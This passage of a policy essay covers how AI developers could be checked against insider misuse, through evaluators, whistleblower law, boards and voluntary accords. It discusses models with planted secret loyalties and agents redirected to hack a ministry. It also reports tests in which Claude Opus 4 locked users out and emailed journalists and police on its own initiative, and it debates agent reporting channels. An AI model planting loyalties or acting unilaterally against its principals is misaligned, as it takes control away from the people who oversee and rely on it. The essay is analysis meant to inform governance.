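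Reviews of written risk reports have uncovered much less than the Hugging Face investigation did, though the attack was already known by the time of that investigation. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In such reviews, the developer presents its evidence and METR criticises the argument, so METR is unlikely to discover something that nobody at the company has written down.

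No outside evaluator appears to have reported a secret loyalty that an insider planted in a commercial model. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because auditors often missed planted behaviours in the experiments. Embedded evaluators may do more good by talking to staff than by testing models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on such risks. In the private-access case, the engineer who objected could tell an evaluator what the chief executive had ordered.

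## Would an employee who reported it be protected?

An engineer at Anthropic who told METR's evaluators about such an order would have to rely on her employer's goodwill, because California's whistleblower laws protect reports only to particular recipients, and an outside evaluator isn't one of them. The law might protect her if she went to the state's attorney general instead, depending on her job, what she had good reason to believe and, above all, what the company had promised in its safety framework.

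### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. A whistleblower law forbids them from punishing someone for reporting certain things. It has to specify who may report, what they may report, to whom, how sure they must be, and what an employer owes for punishing them. A gap in one part can leave someone unprotected even if the other parts are thorough. For example, a law that protects only employees does nothing for a contractor, however many dangers it lists as reportable.

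No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that the laws for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Those laws mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety, so state law is important.

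California has two layers of protection. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which is older than SB 53 and applies in every industry, protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of law. She may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach.

SB 53 adds further protection for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate it.

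It is unclear how many people are covered. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI observes that everyone who works on information security counts as responsible for addressing that risk on a broad reading, but only specialists in catastrophic risk do on a narrow one. The term "federal authority" is also undefined and may not include members of Congress.

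Neither layer protects an employee who goes to the press. SB 53 gives no express protection for doing so, even if the danger is imminent.

### Reporting a danger and reporting a false statement

A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if the danger meets the threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. LawAI calls the casualty figure unprecedented in whistleblower law and worries that it will discourage people from reporting, because the harm from a new technology is hard to estimate. The threshold also excludes most bloodless takeovers, so an employee who learns that an executive is using a model to blackmail legislators can report the blackmail as a crime, but probably not as a catastrophic risk.

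The enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA protects an employee who reports a foreseeable risk before harm occurs. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, not proof. Some critics make the threshold sound even higher than it is. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause, and the newspaper's comparison of laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The mistake probably comes from the definition of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm. The Act's whistleblower provisions use that definition to determine who is covered, not what they may report.

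Reporting a false statement is much easier. A large developer breaches state law if it breaks a promise in its safety framework or makes a false statement about keeping one, and any employee, covered or not, may report the breach. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to log all use of guardrail-free models. An engineer who knows about an unlogged interface can report it without having to predict any deaths. LawAI considers this the first protection for employees who correct a developer's claims about its safety framework, though it applies only to corrections made to the authorities.

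The company may not be liable for the false statement if the staff who wrote it had never heard of the interface, but it has still failed to follow its framework. If the company removes the promise to log, the interface becomes lawful and most employees lose the right to report it.

### When the report accuses the chief executive

Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter a monthly update and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The directors can therefore learn of a complaint even if the chief executive does not want them to.

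If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the Act's duty to share it "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". This removes the duty to tell the accused person but doesn't forbid telling them. A general counsel could therefore show a complaint to the chief executive it accuses without breaking this rule. An employee could argue that such a process isn't reasonable, but the Act doesn't define "reasonable".

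The exception also depends on whom the complaint names. If the engineer in the private-access case accuses only the head of infrastructure, because she doesn't know who gave the order, the chief executive receives her complaint in the quarterly report. The other officers, most of whom work for him, receive it even if she names him.

Anonymity may not help her much either. LawAI points out that nothing expressly bars a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and that identifying one is easier if only a few people can use the system. In the private-access case, the chief executive already knows which engineer objected. A better rule would forbid showing a report, or anything that might identify its author, to anyone it accuses or to that person's subordinates.

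Under SB 53, a covered employee may use the internal system if she is acting in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who reports an honest but weak suspicion can therefore use the system as intended and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

An employee can bypass the company by calling the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which the state must maintain under the provision in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.7* (2026). From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised yearly figures on reports from covered employees. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey of frontier-lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and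 act on them. Koch's organisation ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. It does report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert.

### What an employee can recover

An employee who loses her job after a report can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing that burden on the company helps her a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

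She can also ask the court for an immediate order against the retaliation. The court must consider whether refusing the order would make other employees afraid to speak up, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53 doesn't itself provide for back pay or damages, and Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects this omission to cause further litigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that covered employees can claim damages. That is probably right, since SB 53 leaves every other remedy in state law available, but an employee deciding whether to report would want the question settled beforehand.

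The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a breach of SB 53's main duties. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit deters retaliation much more than the penalty does.

Retaliation can also be hard to recognise from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes its explanation.

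### An engineer, a colleague and a contractor

In the first case, the chief executive orders an engineer to open private access to the model. If the developer's framework includes a promise to log such use, California law protects her report whatever her job is. If there is no such promise, the access is lawful, and she would be protected only if she were a covered employee with reason to fear a catastrophic risk. Her claim would be weak because, although the model may be able to help with a biological weapon, the chief executive says he is discussing lawsuits with it.

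An engineer could make the report by objecting in person to whoever gave the order. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that telling an employer about a breach it already knows of counts as a disclosure. Refusing to carry out the order is riskier. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that California's general whistleblower law protects a refusal only if obeying would actually have broken the law. An engineer who misreads the framework may therefore be protected for complaining but not for refusing.

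In the hidden-loyalty case, a colleague notices a few thousand training examples in which the model secretly favours one of the two engineers. She doesn't know whether they belong to an approved experiment. Her report mainly concerns two co-workers, since the company hasn't knowingly done anything wrong. However, an earlier appeals court decision, *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), extended the general law to reports about fellow employees.

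The employee's protection depends on whether she has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. She might point to computer-crime law, or to a promise in the framework to check training data. Both arguments are plausible but uncertain, and a specific offence of building hidden loyalties into a model would make her position much safer. If she works on safety, she might also report the model as one that evades its developer's control, provided she can connect it to 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The company is likely to welcome her report if the culprits are two junior engineers, but she needs legal protection if the training examples favour someone who can dismiss her.

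SB 53 protects only employees, which is also a problem for a contractor who sees the agents' tasks in the redirected-agents case. He may still count as an employee whatever his contract says, because California treats many people whom companies call contractors as employees. The general law also applies to a "client employer", according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). That term covers a business that gets workers from a staffing agency for its ordinary work. An agency worker at the developer may therefore have a claim against it, though a genuinely independent consultant probably doesn't.

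If the contractor counts as an employee, his protection depends on what he saw. He could be protected for reporting a break-in at the ministry, because the executive who sent the agents committed a crime. The smear campaigns may be legal, so he would be protected for reporting them only if the company had promised to restrict such work, and few frameworks are likely to mention it.

### New York, the EU and Congress

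New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision. The state relies on its general labor law instead, as the San Francisco Public Press reported when the governor signed the original Act. This leaves employees in New York better off in several ways than those in California. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in a similar way in January 2025.

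New York normally requires an employee to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She may skip this step if, for example, she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence, or that he already knows and won't act. Both exceptions fit the private-access case. But a plan to take power through propaganda might not count as a danger to "health or safety".

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It requires member states to protect employees, contractors, shareholders, directors and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for a report. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, which could matter if a chief executive claims to have authorised his own actions. The Directive also protects people who go public in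 some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Companies may reveal a reporter's identity only to the staff who handle reports, unless the reporter agrees to wider disclosure or a law requires it.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU AI Office, which has opened its own reporting channel. An engineer in San Francisco could send it a report, and an expert might read it. But EU member states' laws would be unlikely to stop her American employer from dismissing her in California. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports, so she might also lose her protection under California law.

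Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a public danger. Sayidali and colleagues stress that these dangers include threats to national security, a term that fits a seizure of power better than "health or safety" does. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, among others, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

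The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate's 50 to 46 vote in July fell short of what was needed to start debate on the defence bill.

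In the House, the draft Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections. The draft has since been split into separate bills, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would have replaced state frontier-safety laws with federal ones, so employees in California would need to check whether the federal protections added to their state protections or replaced them.

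| Law | Who may report | What they may report, besides lawbreaking | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Nothing | Agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | A substantial and specific danger to health or safety | Superiors and public bodies |
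| EU Directive, for the AI Act | Workers, contractors, directors, shareholders and others | Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |
| Federal bill, pending | Employees, former employees, contractors | Security lapses, and failure to respond to a danger to the public | Congress, the Justice Department, superiors |

### Why SB 53 protects so few people

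Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators replaced that language between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the bill passed. The newspaper compared the new language with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

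Luskin objects that the enacted text leaves out consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly concern critical safety incidents. She criticises the exception for lawful federal activity, pointing out that the government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still badly harmed people's health. She adds that SB 53 lets companies send disputes to private arbitration, whereas the federal bill would not.

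Ganz and Koch view the Act more favourably, but they think it wrongly puts the heaviest burden on employees. A developer must summarise its risk assessments but needn't report the details of a particular danger before anyone is hurt, so an employee who knows those details has to decide whether to risk her career by reporting them. They also regret that legislators removed the protection for outside evaluators, whom a developer can silence with a non-disclosure agreement.

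Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued for a narrow law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against their employers. He also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. Supporters of a narrow law could add that safety specialists are best able to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports will be better informed.

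SB 53 protects reports to officials or to people within the company. It doesn't protect leaks to the press, which the worry about trade secrets would be a strong reason to exclude. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about the agents would reveal no more to competitors than an employee who did the same. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes the worst unfair complaints.

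Expertise is a better argument, at least for biological weapons. It is weaker for insider misuse, which people may recognise without understanding the model. An accountant may notice a large computing bill, or a technician may be asked to switch off a log.

### Non-disclosure agreements and equity

A company can discourage reports without dismissing anyone. Staff at AI developers often receive much of their pay as equity, which can be worth more than years of salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

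William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade people to reveal they had signed it. Colleagues therefore couldn't easily find out why a critic had gone quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

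SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. California's general whistleblower law already forbade any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting lawbreaking to the government, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026). SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting lawbreaking or a catastrophic risk. A developer can't enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a covered employee who reports such a risk to the attorney general.

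It would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, since he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in public. SB 53 has no specific rule against cancelling an employee's equity either. An employee who lost hers because of a protected report could argue that this was retaliation, but a company can also retaliate less openly. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, and it might leave a critic out of the next sale without giving a reason. A legislature could forbid developers to cancel equity that someone has earned, or to restrict its sale, because of a protected report. It could also make the developer prove that any such decision had another cause.

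### When there are fewer people left to report

Whistleblower laws make each witness more willing to speak, but they can't increase the number of witnesses. Suppose that everyone who sees an executive misuse the company's models has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 40 people see it, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If AI agents do most of the work and only three people see it, the chance falls to

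1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The law would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 5% to about 50% to get back to 87%. These figures are invented, and in practice people watch what their colleagues do before they speak. But no plausible improvement to SB 53 would make employees ten times as willing to risk their careers. In the redirected-agents case, there may be nobody to protect if the contractor is working on something else.

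One response is to have the agents report misuse themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes tests in which the model, given access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to take initiative, sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

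Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that an AI system might in principle report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, it instructs Claude to rule this out because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for such reports.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic's caution. If 30,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 triggers a mistaken report, the agents will make three false accusations a day, or more than a thousand a year. An attorney general's office would soon stop reading them. Someone could also forge documents to make the agents accuse a rival. A more basic objection is that a developer would be training its models to decide for themselves when to act against the people in charge, which is what many safety researchers most want to prevent.

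These objections are weaker against a single mailbox that agents can use but executives can't read or close than against letting agents write to whomever they like, where they are strong. A person outside the chief executive's control, perhaps the independent approver or an embedded evaluator, would read the messages, check them against the logs and decide whether to pursue them. The developer should disclose in the model's constitution that the mailbox exists and who reads it, because a model that secretly informed on its users would have a kind of secret loyalty. The reader would still need help with the volume of messages, because Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny share of what its monitors flag.

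Such a mailbox would help most in the redirected-agents case, where ordinary agents can detect that their target is a ministry. It would probably fail in the private-access case, because a model that has lost its guardrails may also have lost its tendency to report. In the hidden-loyalty case, agents that prepare training data might detect the planted examples, unless they were derived from a model already loyal to the same person.

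AI agents would have no legal protection, and a company could respond to an unwelcome report by retraining them. The law can protect a person who passes on an agent's report, but it would have to cover evaluators as well as employees. That person would also need reasonable cause to believe the report, so they would have to be able to check the logs.

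## Can a board be made to check the chief executive?

An independent approver, an outsider who keeps the logs and a person who reads agents' reports would all need protection from the chief executive. Inside a company, only the board of directors ranks above him. It appoints him, sets his pay and can dismiss him. But most directors work part-time and learn much of what they know about the company from him, and at some AI developers they hold their seats because of him.

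### What directors and officers already owe the company

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have made much of the law on directors' duties. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty by setting up no such system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

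The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades courts dismissed nearly every such suit. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Ice cream made by Blue Bell had given customers listeria, and three of them died. The company made little except ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The court let the suit proceed. In 2021 a judge also allowed a suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. That suit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

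A developer's board that had never discussed who may use its most powerful models would look much like Blue Bell's. But those suits followed deaths, and they usually succeed only where the company has broken a law. Hackers used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, but in 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the company's directors, finding that they had at worst managed a business risk badly. In the private-access case, the company may have broken no law and lost no money, so a shareholder would have few grounds to sue. A statute requiring logging would help here too, because directors who knew the company was violating it and did nothing would then be at risk of liability.

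Officers have a similar duty. In *McDonald's* (2023), shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A developer's head of security who learned of the chief executive's unlogged access would therefore arguably have a duty to tell the board. The judge also held that the officer's own alleged harassment of employees would breach his duty of loyalty. A chief executive who secretly used the company's models for private ends could be accused of the same breach, without anyone having to prove a failure of oversight.

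### Who would bring the suit?

The company owns these claims, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on its behalf only if they show that the directors couldn't consider the matter impartially. They have to show this before they can demand documents in the lawsuit, so they rely on an older right to inspect the company's records.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder can now usually see only formal documents from the previous three years, such as board minutes and presentations, and can rarely see emails. Minutes can still show that directors never discussed a subject, which is how the Blue Bell plaintiff built his case. They are much less likely to show what a chief executive privately told his head of infrastructure.

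The same law makes deals between a company and its controlling shareholder harder to challenge if independent directors approve them. That protection would not cover secret use of a model, because the directors must know the important facts. But a founder could disclose his private use to friendly directors and ask them to approve it, and shareholders would then struggle to overturn their decision. A separate 2024 change lets a company sign a contract requiring a particular shareholder's consent before its board acts. A founder might use such a contract to get a veto over his own dismissal.

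Texas went further in 2025 by letting listed companies refuse suits from shareholders who hold less than 3% of the stock, which is $30 billion in a company worth $1 trillion. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, calls these changes a race to the bottom and says the Texas threshold shields insiders from almost all such suits. Supporters reply that many shareholder suits mainly benefit the lawyers who bring them, which may be true of ordinary business disputes. But private suits were already a weak remedy for insider misuse, because they come years later and need a plaintiff who has heard about it.

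### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

The boards of the five leading American developers can all in principle dismiss the chief executive, but the companies differ in who can replace the board.

| Developer | Board with power over the chief executive | Who chooses its directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | A trust chooses most, and the founders' share largely decides the rest |
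| Google | Alphabet, its parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half the votes |
| Meta | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | Elon Musk has dominant voting power |

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doesn't control the company's votes, so its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace him if they agreed. Meta's chief executive is its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and if the directors dismissed him, he could elect new ones who would reinstate him. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Alphabet's annual reports and Meta's 2025 proxy statement list their founders' voting shares.

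At Meta and xAI, then, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive is close to nominal. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried harder to separate ownership from control, and OpenAI's directors have used their power to dismiss the chief executive.

### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

In November 2023, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and investors could not replace its directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

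OpenAI's employees were loyal to the chief executive, and they also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The board had full legal authority over the chief executive but could not use it without risking the company.

The directors also had poor information. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. Most of the screenshots in it came from another executive, Mira Murati. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. Another of the four, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within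 its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and did not find that concerns about safety or security had caused it.

The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board caught a chief executive misusing a model. Employees who heard only a vague phrase about candour had little reason to side with the directors. They might have reacted differently to a log showing that the chief executive had secretly used the company's agents against a ministry. Still, the episode suggests that a board needs evidence it can show people, and must gather it before the chief executive finds out.

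As AI agents take over more of the work, employees will have less power to force a chief executive's return by threatening to leave. That might make a future board more willing to dismiss one, but if the agents obey the chief executive, he could keep working after his dismissal. The board therefore needs to be able to cut off his access to the models at the moment it dismisses him.

### The attorneys general's conditions

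When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the change because a charity controlled the business. They agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions:

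- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require protective measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can observe all its meetings.
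- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board.

These conditions are stronger than a company policy because OpenAI can't repeal them by itself. The fifth addresses the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, they had almost the same members, including Altman, so the people supervising OpenAI Group were mostly supervising themselves.

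The committee's power to halt a release would not help in the private-access case, because the company has not released the model. The committee also reviews OpenAI's security practices, so it could ask who has unlogged access. But the published conditions do not expressly let it take records directly from the logging system or stop the chief executive from dismissing the head of security. To find out whether the chief executive had unlogged access, the committee might have to ask the same people who would have set it up for him.

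### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it has chosen.

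A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two of the other five for a majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

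This arrangement is better than giving one person control, because a founder who wanted to misuse the company's power would have to persuade three others. But the founders left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so they are less independent of one another than seven strangers would be.

The trust may not have the last word in a serious dispute, either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Employees get their own class of share, with votes on a few special matters, and those votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff forced their board to back down in 2023 by threatening to resign. If that reading of Anthropic's rules is right, its staff could overrule the trust formally. This would protect the company from a foolish trust, but it would also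 help a popular chief executive who had done something wrong.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi describes the trust as a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. That criticism is only partly fair for insider misuse, because people with experience of governments and central banks may recognise a grab for power quite well if someone technical tells them what the models have been doing.

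The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that only independent directors choose new board candidates. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the board's chair and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that chooses them. The trust still picks its own directors, but she helps select others who will judge her brother.

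The founders' share will eventually lapse. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That could be decades away, and if a seizure of power ever becomes possible, it may well be while the founders are still in charge.

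### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Pichai, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

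1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
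4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer is the most relevant to a chief executive, because the auditors would report to people above him. If the committee met them without him, he would find it harder to suppress a bad finding.

However, the Accord concerns models that misbehave and does not mention executives who misuse them. The word "unintended" has much the same effect as "unauthorized" in SB 53. In the redirected-agents case, the agents look for weaknesses in a ministry's network because an executive intends them to. The company's controls could accurately show that every agent had followed its instructions. A committee could read "unintended" to mean against the company's intentions, but the chief executive usually speaks for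 the company.

The Accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as quoted by Business Standard, "almost like a constitution". The signatories accepted only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. It also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill in Congress that contains many of the same ideas.

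A federal task force on AI met for the first time on 15 October and set up a working group to put the Accord into practice, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that another member, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, will develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks.

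The companies' own progress is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic has given METR's evaluators access, which fits the third layer, and has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's committee is older than the Accord. None of the six companies appears to have announced a new board committee specifically to meet the commitment, though they may be setting them up privately.

### Risk committees at banks

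After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banking groups to have board risk committees in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The committee must include at least one person with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, an independent director must chair it, and at the largest banks the chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive.

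There is some evidence that such a reporting line matters. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better during the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But both studies looked at arrangements that banks had chosen. Cautious banks may be more likely to have a powerful risk officer, in which case forcing the arrangement on a reckless bank would achieve less than these results suggest.

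Silicon Valley Bank had the required committee and still collapsed in March 2023. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions. It also found that management did not give the board adequate information.

Wells Fargo's directors had a similar problem after staff opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2015 managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over this. The directors' own investigation later found that they learned the total was about 5,300 only in 2016, from a settlement with regulators. The committee had met and asked questions, but managers chose which number to give it.

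### Audit committees and signed certificates

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took control of a company's outside auditor away from management and gave it to an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. It must have a way to receive anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some rules about boards, but not from the audit committee requirement.

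The Act also requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They must confirm that, to their knowledge, the report contains no false statements, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers. Wilfully signing a false certificate is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

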